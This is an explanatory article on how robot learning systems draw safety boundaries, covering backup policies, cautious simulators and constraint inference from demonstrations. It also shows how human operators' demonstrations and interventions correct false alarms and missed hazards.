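# Human operators as a source of safety in robot learning: correcting a learned safety boundary with manual demonstrations

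## What is a learned safety boundary, and how can it be wrong?

Many rescue robots drive on tracks and carry extra, shorter tracks called flippers, which tilt up and down to help the robot over steps and rubble. *A Machine Learning System for Controlling a Rescue Robot* (Wiley, Bratko and Sammut, 2017) points out that setting the flippers takes skill from the operator. Researchers have built several controllers that learn this skill from demonstrations or by trial and error. With trial and error, a robot facing its first step has no record of climbing it, and a bad first attempt may tip the robot onto its back. The software therefore needs a way to judge the climb before the robot tries it. It can use a learned safety boundary, which is a dividing line, estimated from data or simulation, between what the robot may do and what it must avoid.

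A person can help draw that boundary. Someone who drives the robot over the step by hand shows that the climb is possible, and someone who stops it short of a drop gives the software a warning it lacked. How much these demonstrations prove depends on what the boundary is supposed to separate and which side of it the mistakes fall on.

### States, actions and the safety function

The usual terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. The *state* is the software's description of the robot and its surroundings. An *action* is a command the robot can carry out, a *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and *exploration* means trying actions whose results the robot has not yet recorded. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) adds safety to this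 framework as a set of constraints. Some constraints must always hold, some must hold with a chosen probability, and others are only encouraged by a penalty for breaking them.

*Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, by Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, describes an experiment with a simple state, action and policy. A tracked robot started in front of a wooden pallet and drove forward at constant speed for 30 seconds. The state was the pitch of the robot's body and the height of the terrain about 20 cm ahead. The action was one angle for the front flippers and one for the rear. The policy was a linear formula with six adjustable parameters, and the learning algorithm searched for the values that took the robot furthest. A run counted as unsafe if the robot toppled, struck the ground or the pallet hard, or hit something with a delicate part such as a sensor.

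The reward alone did not keep this robot safe. When the search ran in simulation without a safety constraint, the share of safe runs soon dropped almost to zero, because the fast policies slammed the robot into the ground. One of these unconstrained searches also reached a higher reward than any constrained one. The highest-reward behaviour was unsafe, so the search needed something other than the reward to mark off the unsafe region.

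A *safety function* is a learned or computed rule that takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns whether it is safe or how safe it is. The *safety boundary* separates what the function classifies as safe from what it classifies as unsafe. If the function returns a number, the boundary lies where that number crosses a chosen threshold, so changing the threshold moves the boundary.

### Looking ahead with a backup policy

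*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines safety in terms that researchers still build on, though it dealt with a gas turbine rather than a robot. A *fatal transition* is a step from one state to the next whose reward falls below a fixed limit that stands for damage. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. It is *critical* if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*.

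Their simulated turbine shows why the supercritical states are the awkward ones. It has two state variables, fuel *f* and "humming" *h*, a vibration in the combustion chamber. At each step the controller raises the fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new humming is 2 × (new fuel) × (old humming), apart from a small floor, so it grows while the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks below that. The reward is 4*f*² − ((*h* − *f*/5)/5)², and anything under −1 counts as fatal. Take two turbines at fuel 0.80, one humming at 1.0 and the other at 2.5, and cut the fuel at every step. The equations then give:

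| Step | Fuel | Humming, calm turbine | Reward | Humming, loud turbine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 3.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.81 | 5.25 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 2.73 | 1.42 | 6.83 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 3.28 | 1.04 | 8.19 | −1.16 |

The two turbines start with nearly the same reward, but the loud one passes the damage limit at step 4. No other choice of actions from step 0 onward would have prevented this, because more fuel only makes the humming grow faster.

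A useful safety function therefore has to take future rewards into account. The function used by Hans and colleagues estimates the lowest reward that would occur if the system took a given action now and then followed a *backup policy*, a controller meant to bring the system from a critical state back to a safe one. Their hand-written backup policy raises the fuel level when it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. Under that policy, the lowest future reward is about 0.4 for the calm turbine and about −2.2 for the loud one, so the function distinguishes two states that the current reward does not. The system records these lowest rewards as it explores and fits a quadratic function to them to estimate the lowest reward for actions it has not tried.

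Some plants have no ready-made controller that can serve as a backup. For these the researchers learn one from recorded data, with a changed version of the Bellman equation, the recursion that reinforcement learning normally uses to add up future rewards:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min [ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ]

Here *s* and *a* are the current state and action, *s′* is a possible next state and *R* is the immediate reward. The value of an action is now the worst single reward it leads to, assuming the least favourable next state and the best possible choices after that. The system explores in levels. It tries every action the safety function permits from the starting state, then does the same from the new states it found, and so on.

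Hans and colleagues ran this twice on the simulated turbine, and neither run produced a fatal transition. One run used the hand-written backup policy. The other learned its backup policy from a teacher's run of 324 steps and explored a smaller area. The researchers thought the teacher's run was too short, which made the learned backup policy worse at avoiding low rewards, so the safety function ruled out actions unnecessarily early. This is an early case of a demonstration's limits affecting the safety boundary learned from it, although the two runs also used different path-planning methods, which may account for some of the difference. The reduced exploration did little harm in so small a problem, since one of the two learning methods still found the optimal policy from the data.

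*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still uses the backup idea. Its method explores optimistically and falls back on a conservative policy when needed. The paper includes a proof that the method is safe during learning and reports tests on real hardware.

### Three meanings of "safe"

When the rescue robot is halfway up the step with its nose high in the air, it is safe in one sense, because nothing has broken. A skilled driver might still be able to bring it down unharmed by moving the rear flippers, but the policy driving it might not make that move.

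These are different properties, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give each an exact form:

- **No damage now.** The state lies in the *constraint set*, the set of states in which the designer requires the system to remain.
- **Recoverable.** The state lies in a *control-invariant set* within the constraint set: from every state in it, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside for all future time.
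- **Safe under the robot's own policy.** The state lies in a set, again within the constraint set, that is *forward invariant* under that policy: every run that starts inside stays inside when that policy does the driving.

Each property is stricter than the one above it. The loud turbine at step 0, for example, was undamaged but unrecoverable. Writers do not always distinguish between the properties. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that researchers often define a "failure state" to include every state from which catastrophic failure is inevitable. This definition includes states where nothing has yet gone wrong.

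Whether a boundary is wrong about a state can depend on what the boundary is meant to measure. Hans and colleagues' function measures safety under one backup policy. If that policy cannot rescue the robot from a steep pitch but a better controller could, calling the state unsafe is correct for that policy but wrong as a claim that the robot cannot recover.

The same distinction limits what a manual run can establish. If an operator drives over the pallet without harm, the recording contains one sequence of actions that avoided damage to this robot from the states along the way. At most, this is evidence that those states are recoverable with that operator, on that pallet, and with the grip available that day. The operator may have caught a slipping track in a way the learned policy would not. Strict recoverability also covers the whole future, while a recording is finite, so the run has to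 end somewhere the robot can safely stay, such as flat ground. Where chance plays a part, one successful crossing may be luck and falls short of the guarantee that Hans and colleagues require.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A safety function can wrongly classify a safe state as unsafe (a *false alarm*) or an unsafe state as safe (a *missed hazard*). These names are useful because the statistical terms are easy to confuse. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) identifies "false negatives", unsafe states classified as safe, as the most dangerous error, but a few sentences later it appears to count the same error as "false positives".

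A missed hazard can destroy the robot or whatever it hits, and a false alarm stops the robot from doing something it could have done safely. Wang and colleagues measured the rates of both errors on a simulated car simple enough for them to compute the true boundary numerically. One hand-designed safety function had a missed-hazard rate of 25.5%, and the car using it crashed in 32 of 100 trials. A neural control barrier function, a type of learned function that limits how fast the car may approach the boundary, missed no hazards but had a false-alarm rate of 36.8%. The car using it never crashed and got further round the track than with any other method, presumably because it had little need to enter the states that were wrongly marked unsafe.

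False alarms can sometimes keep a robot from finishing its task. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, using a safety filter that braked whenever it rejected an action. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but nearly half of all episodes ended in a collision. With a filter that worked from the planner's own compressed picture of the scene, collisions fell to about 4%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals and in most other cases stopped.

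This happened because the compression discarded the block, which was visible in the camera images. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs, raising one false alarm per pair, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, missing one hazard per pair. When a safety function cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, the designer can only choose between a false alarm and a missed hazard.

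Most designers prefer false alarms to missed hazards. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, for example, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues train a deliberately pessimistic safety estimate to bound the chance of catastrophic failure at every round of training. But false alarms increase steeply as the limit on missed hazards tightens. Mootz and colleagues also tested a filter that received the full state, including the block. It refused 5% of safe actions when set to let through at most 20% of hazards, 26% at a limit of 2%, and 60% at a limit of 0.2%. These figures come from one small simulated maze and one kind of classifier, so the exact rates will not carry over to other robots.

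### The cautious simulator

Pecka and colleagues applied the same preference to the rescue robot at the pallet. They judged each policy in a *cautious simulator*, which may classify safe behaviour as unsafe but must never classify unsafe behaviour as safe. They describe several ways to achieve this. The designer can build caution into the simulator from the start, or add noise to its inputs and outputs. When an influential quantity is uncertain, such as the grip between track and soil, the designer can run the simulation with several values and keep the worst outcome. A climb that succeeds with good grip but fails with poor grip then counts as unsafe, even if the real pallet has excellent grip.

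In most of the experiments, at least 80% of the policies the search settled on were supposed to be safe in the simulator, but the share was usually lower. The researchers protected the robot with a separate check, testing every candidate policy in the simulator and running only those that passed on the robot. After two rounds of ten real runs each, the average reward was 0.85, slightly above the 0.80 of the best simulated policy, so the caution did not prevent good performance in this task.

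A simulator can be cautious only about the uncertainties that someone thought to include. Pecka and colleagues estimated weights, friction and other quantities by hand, and they say these estimates must be precise enough for the simulator to be assumed cautious. But if nobody modelled a rotten board in the pallet, varying the friction will not reveal it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports a similar check on an estimated safe region. Varying the model's parameters by 5% revealed no unsafe states inside the region, but the paper notes that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Errors in a learned model can also pass into the safety function built on it, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns.

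### Where an operator comes in

A simulator designed to err towards "unsafe" can label safe states as unsafe. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* (Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda, 2015) takes the core of its safety function from such a simulator, and possibly from manually given examples too, then trains a classifier to extend it to safe states that the simulator fails to recognise. If a robot acts on a missed hazard, the resulting damage will sooner or later reveal the error. But the robot can't correct a false alarm from its own experience, because it stays away from the state and collects no data there.

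The *operator*, the person who drives, watches or stops the robot during learning, can supply missing evidence of the boundary's errors in three ways. The operator can complete a safe run and record its states and actions as a *demonstration*, which can reveal false alarms along that route. The operator can also deliberately take the robot into a region it avoids, which can reveal false alarms that the robot would never discover by itself. Finally, the operator can make an *intervention* by stopping the robot or taking over from its policy. This can reveal a hazard that the safety function missed, if the operator was right about the danger.

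## How do an operator's safe runs give the robot its first boundary?

Suppose an operator drives a tracked robot across a cluttered room ten times and nothing breaks. The recordings contain only safe states. To draw a boundary, the software has to use them to infer where unsafe states begin, even though no run reached one.

There are two common ways to get a first boundary from an operator's safe runs. One is to treat states close to the recorded ones as safe and those further away as unknown. The other is to look for shortcuts the operator could have taken but didn't, and to conclude that something on them was dangerous. The two approaches lead to different mistakes. The second can mark a safe place as dangerous, because a person can stay out of a place for many other reasons.

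### Staying close to the recorded states

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) built a full learning method on closeness, called Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). It starts from a *baseline behaviour* that does the task safely but badly. In their experiments the baseline was always an automatic controller, though they note that most earlier work with teachers used people.

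PI-SRL stores *cases*. Each case holds a state, the action the baseline took there, and an estimate of the reward that follows. When the system reaches a new state *s*, it measures the distance to the nearest stored state and applies a very simple safety function:

risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than θ, and 1 otherwise

States with risk 0 are "known" and all others are "unknown". The threshold θ is the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the baseline, so a state is known if it lies within about one average step of a recorded state.

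Recording the baseline and then copying the nearest stored action can fail. García and Fernández tried this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind. After 100 runs and 600,000 stored cases, the helicopter still crashed continuously. Each copied action was slightly wrong for the helicopter's current state, and the errors added up until it reached states unlike any on record, where the nearest stored action was even worse.

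PI-SRL therefore lets the copy act from the beginning. Whenever the copy reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over and the system stores its actions, so the memory fills with states that the copy reaches. In the helicopter task, a memory limited to 49,735 cases was enough for the copy to avoid crashing. In a simulated parking task, the baseline rarely had to take over after 40 to 50 trials, and the car hit nothing during those trials.

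At this point the system can do only what the baseline does. To improve, it adds random noise to the stored actions in known states. The noise follows a bell curve whose width, σ, the researchers call the risk parameter. The larger σ is, the further the robot strays from familiar routes into unknown states, where the baseline takes over again until the robot returns to a known state.

After each run, PI-SRL checks whether the total reward came within 5% of the best run so far. If it did, PI-SRL adds the unknown states from that run as new cases and replaces a stored action with the noisy one wherever the noisy action did better than expected. When the memory is full, PI-SRL deletes the cases it uses least, so the boundary can shrink in some places while it grows in others.

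### What the noise buys

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and a business game, all in simulation. In the parking task with σ = 0.0009, the car had no collisions in 500 trials but parked only slightly better than the baseline. At σ = 0.09, the system earned its highest total reward but collided 78.8 times on average, or in about one trial in six. At σ = 0.9, it collided more often and earned less.

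The helicopter showed the same trade-off. It never crashed with σ at 0.0009 or below, but it hovered poorly. Raising σ to 0.009 cut the total penalty over 5,000 runs from about 180 million to 76 million, but some of those runs ended in crashes. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on this task had a slightly lower penalty, 71 million, but far more crashes.

So the system learned little at the settings that kept it safe. The recommended way to choose σ is to start at 0.0000009 and raise it until the policy is good or the damage is high. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a rescue robot the search would break parts.

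Using a person as the baseline would also be hard in practice, because PI-SRL takes an action from the baseline every time the system enters an unknown state, and the helicopter trained for thousands of runs of up to 6,000 steps each. An operator could easily supply the first recordings, but standing by to rescue the robot throughout training is a much bigger job. A robot that learns from a person's runs would therefore probably also need an automatic backup policy.

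### Where closeness goes wrong

The distance rule is based on the idea that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, which is true on open floor but not at the edge of a cliff. Suppose an operator drives a robot along a ledge, 6 cm from the drop, and the software records a position every 10 cm. θ is the average step, 10 cm, so the safety function accepts positions up to 4 cm beyond the edge. García and Fernández assume that every damaging state lies in the unknown region, and they warn that a badly chosen θ can label an unknown state as known. As the ledge example shows, their own method for setting θ can also do this if the demonstration passes close to a hazard.

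Conditions can also change after the recording. The parking experiments normally added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the steering. When the researchers raised this to 0.3 and set σ to zero, the car repeatedly hit the wall using the same stored cases that had previously been free of collisions. The car was as close to the stored states as before, but the stored actions no longer took it to the same places.

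The opposite error, marking a safe state as unknown, is more common because most safe states are far from any recording. In the parking task, the baseline always drove round the upper side of an obstacle. During training at high noise, PI-SRL found a shorter route round the lower side and eventually deleted the cases for the old one. The safety function had initially marked the lower route as unknown because it was far from the states the baseline had visited, although a car could drive it safely.

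An operator who always passes the pallet on the left would have the same effect, because the recordings don't show whether the places an operator never goes are unsafe.

### Drawing a region around the demonstrations

A fixed threshold gives every recorded state the same reach, however isolated it is. A *one-class support vector machine* instead learns one boundary from all the recorded states together. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both safe and unsafe states, but this one needs only the safe ones. It looks for a small region that contains most of them, using a score of the form

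g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

where *x* is the state to judge and the *xᵢ* are recorded states. Each recorded state adds to the score of its surroundings, with a weight αᵢ set by training, and γ determines how quickly that contribution fades with distance. The score is positive inside the region and negative outside.

Another setting, ν, limits the share of recorded states that training may leave outside the region. At ν = 0.05, for example, the classifier may treat up to 5% of them as outliers. This keeps a few odd measurements from stretching the region, but it can also cause false alarms in states the operator visited.

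The trimming can remove important states. A robot may begin every run in a charging bay and never return to it, so the bay makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded states and may fall outside the region. One remedy is to fit a separate classifier for each time step. This works well when the runs line up in time but otherwise needs more data.

Because the score is a number, it can also steer a robot back towards familiar states. One recovery policy for robot arms works like this:

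1. The learned policy proposes a movement *u*. The arm carries it out only if g(x) is greater than λ‖u‖, where λ is a caution setting. Large movements therefore need a larger margin.
2. If the margin is too small, the arm makes a tiny random movement and computes the score again.
3. If the score rose, the arm takes a small step in the same direction. If it fell, the arm steps the opposite way.
4. The steps shrink as the score approaches zero, so an arm that cannot find its way back comes to a stop.

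This procedure provably keeps the arm out of unsafe states if the arm comes to rest between steps, there is a known limit on how far each command can move it, the score does not change too abruptly from one state to the next, and the learned region contains no unsafe states. The demonstrations include no unsafe states, so they cannot be used to check the last condition. The guarantee also does not apply to a hovering helicopter, because it does not come to rest between steps.

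In a simulated task where an arm pushed a cylinder past forbidden areas, recovery reduced collisions by 83% but also reduced task performance by 35%. A trained program gave the demonstrations for that task. On a da Vinci surgical robot that had to follow a line while a platform disturbed it, recovery reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 12% and raised successes from 24% to 52%. The other 36% of runs with recovery presumably ended with the arm stopped short.

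In the simulated test, the researchers left the joint angles out of the state because irrelevant measurements often made the classifier need much more data, so a person still has to decide which measurements matter for safety.

### What a detour can reveal

If an operator makes a detour around a patch of floor that looks empty, that patch may be unsafe. *Constraint inference* turns this suspicion into a calculation. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the operator was trying to minimise a known quantity, such as distance, and found the best safe route by that measure. Every better route that the robot could physically have driven must then pass through at least one unsafe state.

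A small grid shows how this works. The robot can move to any neighbouring cell, at a cost of 1 for a straight move and about 1.41 for a diagonal one. The operator drives from A2 to D2 by way of B3 and C3:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | driven | driven | |
| **2** | start | | | goal |
| **1** | | | | |

This route has a length of 3.83, while the straight one through B2 and C2 has a length of 3. If the operator wanted the shortest safe route, then B2, C2 or both must be forbidden, but we can't tell which from this run. We also can't learn anything about row 1 from it, because every route through row 1 is at least as long as the one the operator took.

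In a second task, the operator drives from B1 straight up through B2 to B3. This shows that B2 is safe, so the forbidden cell must be C2. The detour in the first task and the ordinary run in the second are enough to identify C2, even though nobody has driven into it or labelled it.

Chou and colleagues treat this as a problem of assigning 0 or 1 to every cell, where 1 means unsafe. The values along each demonstrated route must add up to 0, and those along each more efficient route must add up to at least 1. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the software sets it to 0 and looks for a solution. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe.

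On a real robot, the routes more efficient than the operator's are too numerous to list, so the software samples them. It starts with one, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it drivable and more efficient than the operator's, and repeats. A whole new route is weak evidence, since the hazard could be anywhere along it. The researchers therefore also keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary a short piece, because if only one point has moved, the hazard must be at that point.

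They tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps of such a grid, and each demonstration rules some of them out:

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using visited cells only | Maps left, using avoided shortcuts too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in two doubtful cells. No further task could distinguish these maps, because no task has a more efficient route through just one of those cells.

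### Ranking the explanations

People rarely drive the exact shortest route, so it helps to ask how probable a route would be under each possible map. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward:

P(route) = e^(β × reward) / Z

Here *Z* is the sum of e^(β × reward) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how strictly the operator pursues the reward. When β is zero, the operator moves at random, and when it is very high, they almost always take the best route.

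Forbidding a cell removes routes from *Z* and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best explanation is therefore the one that removes the most tempting routes without removing any that the operator took. In the small grid, let the reward be minus the distance, set β to 1, and count only the seven routes that move one column to the right at each step. The probability of the operator's first run is then:

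| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the operator's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12% |
| B1 | 5 | 16% |
| C2 | 4 | 25% |
| B2 and C2 | 2 | 50% |
| Every cell off the route | 1 | 100% |

A forbidden C2 explains the run better than a forbidden B1, because C2 blocks the straight route. The evidence is much stronger if the operator is known to be strict about distance. At β = 5, the run has a probability of 1.5% on an empty grid or with B1 forbidden, but 25% with C2 forbidden.

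The map in the bottom row of the table fits best, but it forbids everything the operator didn't do, which is the most extreme form of the distance rule's mistake. Scobee and Sastry point out this problem and avoid it by adding one constraint at a time. They always choose the constraint that rules out the most probability, and they stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a set amount.

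In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into squares one foot wide. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free ones. A looser stopping rule would have found more of the obstacle but risked marking more free squares. In a simulated grid, a loose rule with fewer than ten demonstrations gave an excellent fit to the data but a high share of false constraints, so a good fit is poor evidence that the boundary is right.

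Later work moved beyond small grids. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the likelihood argument. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applies that argument to continuous movement by approximating the system with a table of states. The paper reports that constraints inferred for a simulated pendulum transferred well to the original system. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) describes the safe set with a few adjustable parameters.

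### A known goal and a careful driver

This inference depends on knowing what the operator wanted. If the operator in the small grid went through row 3 because the camera had a better view from there, the method would still forbid C2. That would be a false alarm, because the method would have mistaken a preference for a hazard. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists two assumptions of Scobee and Sastry's method as known rewards and demonstrations that obey every constraint.

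Scobee and Sastry handled this problem well in their walking experiment by first recording people crossing the empty space and learning the walkers' preferences from those recordings. Any new detour after they added the obstacle was then more likely to be a response to it. This method is hard to use in a collapsed building, where nobody can remove the hazards and record the operator again, though recording the operator on a training ground might work.

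The operator also has to drive well. Chou and colleagues allow for a run that costs up to a fraction δ more than the best safe route. Only routes with a lower cost than the run's cost divided by 1 + δ are then certain to be unsafe. In the small grid, if the operator's run costs at most 10% more than the best safe route, that route must cost at least 3.48, so the straight route, which costs 3, must be unsafe. But the detour was only 28% longer than the straight route. If operators sometimes waste that much, the detour doesn't show that the straight route is unsafe.

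The researchers tested this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated routes with less than 90% of the human route's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a route being unsafe fell steadily to zero. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels were bound to be wrong.

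Even a perfect driver's runs leave large gaps in what the robot can learn about a hazard. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, only unsafe states within Δx of the hazard's edge can be identified with certainty. To identify a state deeper inside, the software would need a route that jumps in and out of the hazard without touching any other unsafe state. Long straight edges are also difficult to learn. If the operator is minimizing distance, driving straight past a wall is already the shortest route, so there is no avoided shortcut to learn from.

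Safe runs also don't reveal hazards that operators have no reason to approach. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the method never identified one forbidden action, a diagonal move away from the goal, because an operator would hardly ever have made that move anyway. For the same reason, it would not mark a hole in a corner that no sensible route crosses, and a robot that treated unmarked cells as safe could drive into the hole.

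Careless runs cause the same kind of error. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot forbid anything that appears in a demonstration, so one lucky drive across a rotten board rules the board out as a hazard, no matter how often the operator avoided it on other runs. The distance rule has the same problem, since it would store that drive as a safe case.

The two approaches work better together. Visited states can count as provisionally safe and blamed states as provisionally unsafe, while everything else can stay unknown until someone tests it. The distance rule correctly labels the corner with the hole as unknown. It might well have accepted C2, because the operator drove through the neighbouring cells, but the shortcut the operator avoided corrects that.

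### Letting the operator mark the risk

Much of this guesswork arises because the operator doesn't say which situations are unsafe. Failed demonstrations would supply unsafe examples directly, but they would require actual failures. In *Towards Learning of Safety Knowledge from Human Demonstrations*, Ertle, Tokic and colleagues (2012) instead had the person show the task and signal when a situation became risky. They were interested in hazards between objects that a collision detector would miss, such as a hot iron left standing on a cloth.

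*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) describes the experiments in detail. The demonstrator moved objects by hand, without a robot, and wore a head-mounted camera to imitate a robot's changing viewpoint. Markers on the objects let the software measure their positions, angles and speeds. The data counted as normal unless someone was pressing a key to signal risk. In one task, the danger was an iron lying still on the ironing board, while moving it, standing it upright or putting it in its holder was safe. In the other, the danger was a narrow object stacked upright on top of another, where it might topple.

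The demonstrator has to approach the hazard without setting it off, so the marked region includes a small safety margin around the real danger. The demonstrator also has to mark the hazard from all sides, because the learned boundary may be open on any side left unmarked.

Ertle trained three kinds of classifier on three runs of about two minutes each and tested them on a fourth. The most useful was a decision tree, which sorts situations through a series of yes-or-no questions. It recognised 85% of the risky moments in the ironing task. In the stacking task, the third run made it worse, and it recognised only 61%, down from 75% after two runs. Even when the test run was added to the training data, it recognised only 63%. More of the same data would probably not have fixed this. The labels may have been inconsistent, or the measurements may not have separated risky stacks from safe ones clearly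 enough.

In each of the two tasks, a different neural network recognised risk slightly better than the tree after three runs. The tree's advantage was that a person could read it. For ironing, it tested sensible conditions, such as whether the iron was moving fast enough and whether it was standing upright. It also had a branch, which Ertle calls a fragment, that tested another angle. A safety engineer could spot and remove such a branch. The distance scores and inferred grids don't allow quite that kind of check.

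For severe hazards, Ertle recommends using the method only while engineers are designing the system and can verify what it has learned. He thinks it might also be worth considering once the robot is in use, for tasks with minor consequences.

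## How does an operator correct safe regions that the robot calls unsafe?

A robot avoids the states it has labeled unsafe, so it can't discover which of those labels are wrong. An operator has to drive it into those states and record what happens. The software then has to expand the safe region enough to be useful without including dangerous states.

### A cautious core and a classifier that extends it

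Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda's *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* presents a framework for this kind of extension. It is meant for search and rescue robots, which work in unknown places with imprecise sensor data. The cautious simulator and any manual examples supply a core set of safe states, and a classifier called a Neyman-Pearson support vector machine extends that set.

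A state enters the core because a simulated run ended well under cautious assumptions or because someone supplied it as a safe example, while a state enters the extension because it resembles other safe states. The extension therefore gives the robot most of its new freedom, but it is also where a missed hazard is most likely.

*Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis proposal that builds on this work, explains why field robots need such an approach. Most reinforcement learning assumes that the system can start again after a bad action, but a "deadly" action can destroy a robot that is too expensive to simply replace. The safe exploration methods that would suit such robots usually need a precise model, which is very hard to get from sensor readings in an unknown place. A cautious simulator can be less precise, as long as its errors are false alarms.

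### Limiting one error while reducing the other

An ordinary classifier tries to make as few mistakes as possible in total, so it will accept one more missed hazard if that removes two false alarms. A Neyman-Pearson classifier puts a ceiling on missed hazards first and then removes as many false alarms as it can under that ceiling:

minimise P(called unsafe | safe)

subject to P(called safe | unsafe) ≤ α

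The vertical bar means "given that the state is". With α = 0.05, the function may accept at most one in twenty unsafe states.

If we knew exactly how often each state *x* occurs among the safe states and among the unsafe ones, the best rule would be to call *x* safe whenever

p(x | safe) / p(x | unsafe) > k

and to choose *k* so that the share of missed hazards comes to α. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, named after two statisticians who worked on the same problem for scientific tests. A robot's designer doesn't know those frequencies and has to learn the boundary from examples. One standard way to do this with a support vector machine is to charge different prices for the two errors:

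minimise ½‖w‖² + C_safe × (sum of ξ over safe examples) + C_unsafe × (sum of ξ over unsafe examples)

Here *w* describes the boundary, and a small ‖w‖ leaves a wide margin between the two groups. Each ξ measures how far an example falls short of the correct side of the margin. The designer raises C_unsafe and retrains until the share of missed hazards on held-out examples falls below α.

That measurement can take few examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) puts the same kind of limit on a robot's warning system, so that it fails to give an alert in fewer than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations. The method needs as few as 1/ε data points because it relies on ranking. Suppose the designer keeps back 19 unsafe examples, scores each one for how safe it looks, and accepts only states that score higher than all 19. A new unsafe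 state from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and being accepted.

That 5% is an average over many possible sets of 19 examples, and an unlucky set can produce a worse threshold. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold accepts no more than 5% of unsafe states, the designer needs 59 unsafe examples.

Both calculations require examples that are truly unsafe, but a cautious simulator also labels some safe examples unsafe. Suppose a robot can climb steps up to 18 cm, its simulator allows only 10 cm, and every step height from 0 to 30 cm is equally common. The simulator labels everything from 10 to 30 cm unsafe, although 40% of that range is safe. If the classifier may accept only 5% of the heights labeled unsafe, the boundary can move by at most 1 cm, from 10 to 11 cm. Moving it further requires someone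 to correct the labels.

### The correction loop

An operator and the software can make such corrections in a loop:

1. The operator picks a region that the safety function calls unsafe and that the robot could use.
2. The operator judges whether the region is really dangerous, using information that the function lacks. They might walk up to the step and stand on it, or remember driving over similar ones.
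3. If it seems safe, the operator drives in by small increments, starting from states inside the present boundary and keeping a way back.
4. The software records the states, the actions and the outcome, including runs that the operator broke off.
5. It adds the new examples to the training data, removes the simulator labels that they contradict, and retrains the classifier.
6. It measures missed hazards again on unsafe examples that played no part in the training. If their share is above α, it rejects the new boundary.

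The small increments in stage 3 give the operator a chance to notice trouble early, such as the robot pitching a little further at each height, before it topples. Recording how close each run came to damage also helps. The simulator in the 2016 pallet experiment by Pecka and colleagues used deceleration to detect hard impacts, and a real robot can measure deceleration with accelerometers. With this measurement, a climb with a gentle landing gives the classifier more information than one that barely stayed below the limit.

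When the operator stops a run early, the climb is harder to label as safe or dangerous, because the robot may have been about to fall or the operator may just have been nervous. The software can leave the last part of the run unlabelled.

The software needs to record the operator's action as well as the state. An operator who climbs a step with the front flippers raised has shown that the step is safe with the flippers raised. If the software records only the height of the step, the retrained function may accept the same climb with the flippers flat.

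Retraining can also leave the boundary unchanged. In the pallet experiment, the group simulated about 2,000 runs, and a support vector machine may treat a single manual run added to a data set of that size as an outlier. The designer can give manual examples more weight or delete contradictory labels within a chosen radius of them. A very small radius corrects only one spot on one pallet, while a very large one can remove true warnings.

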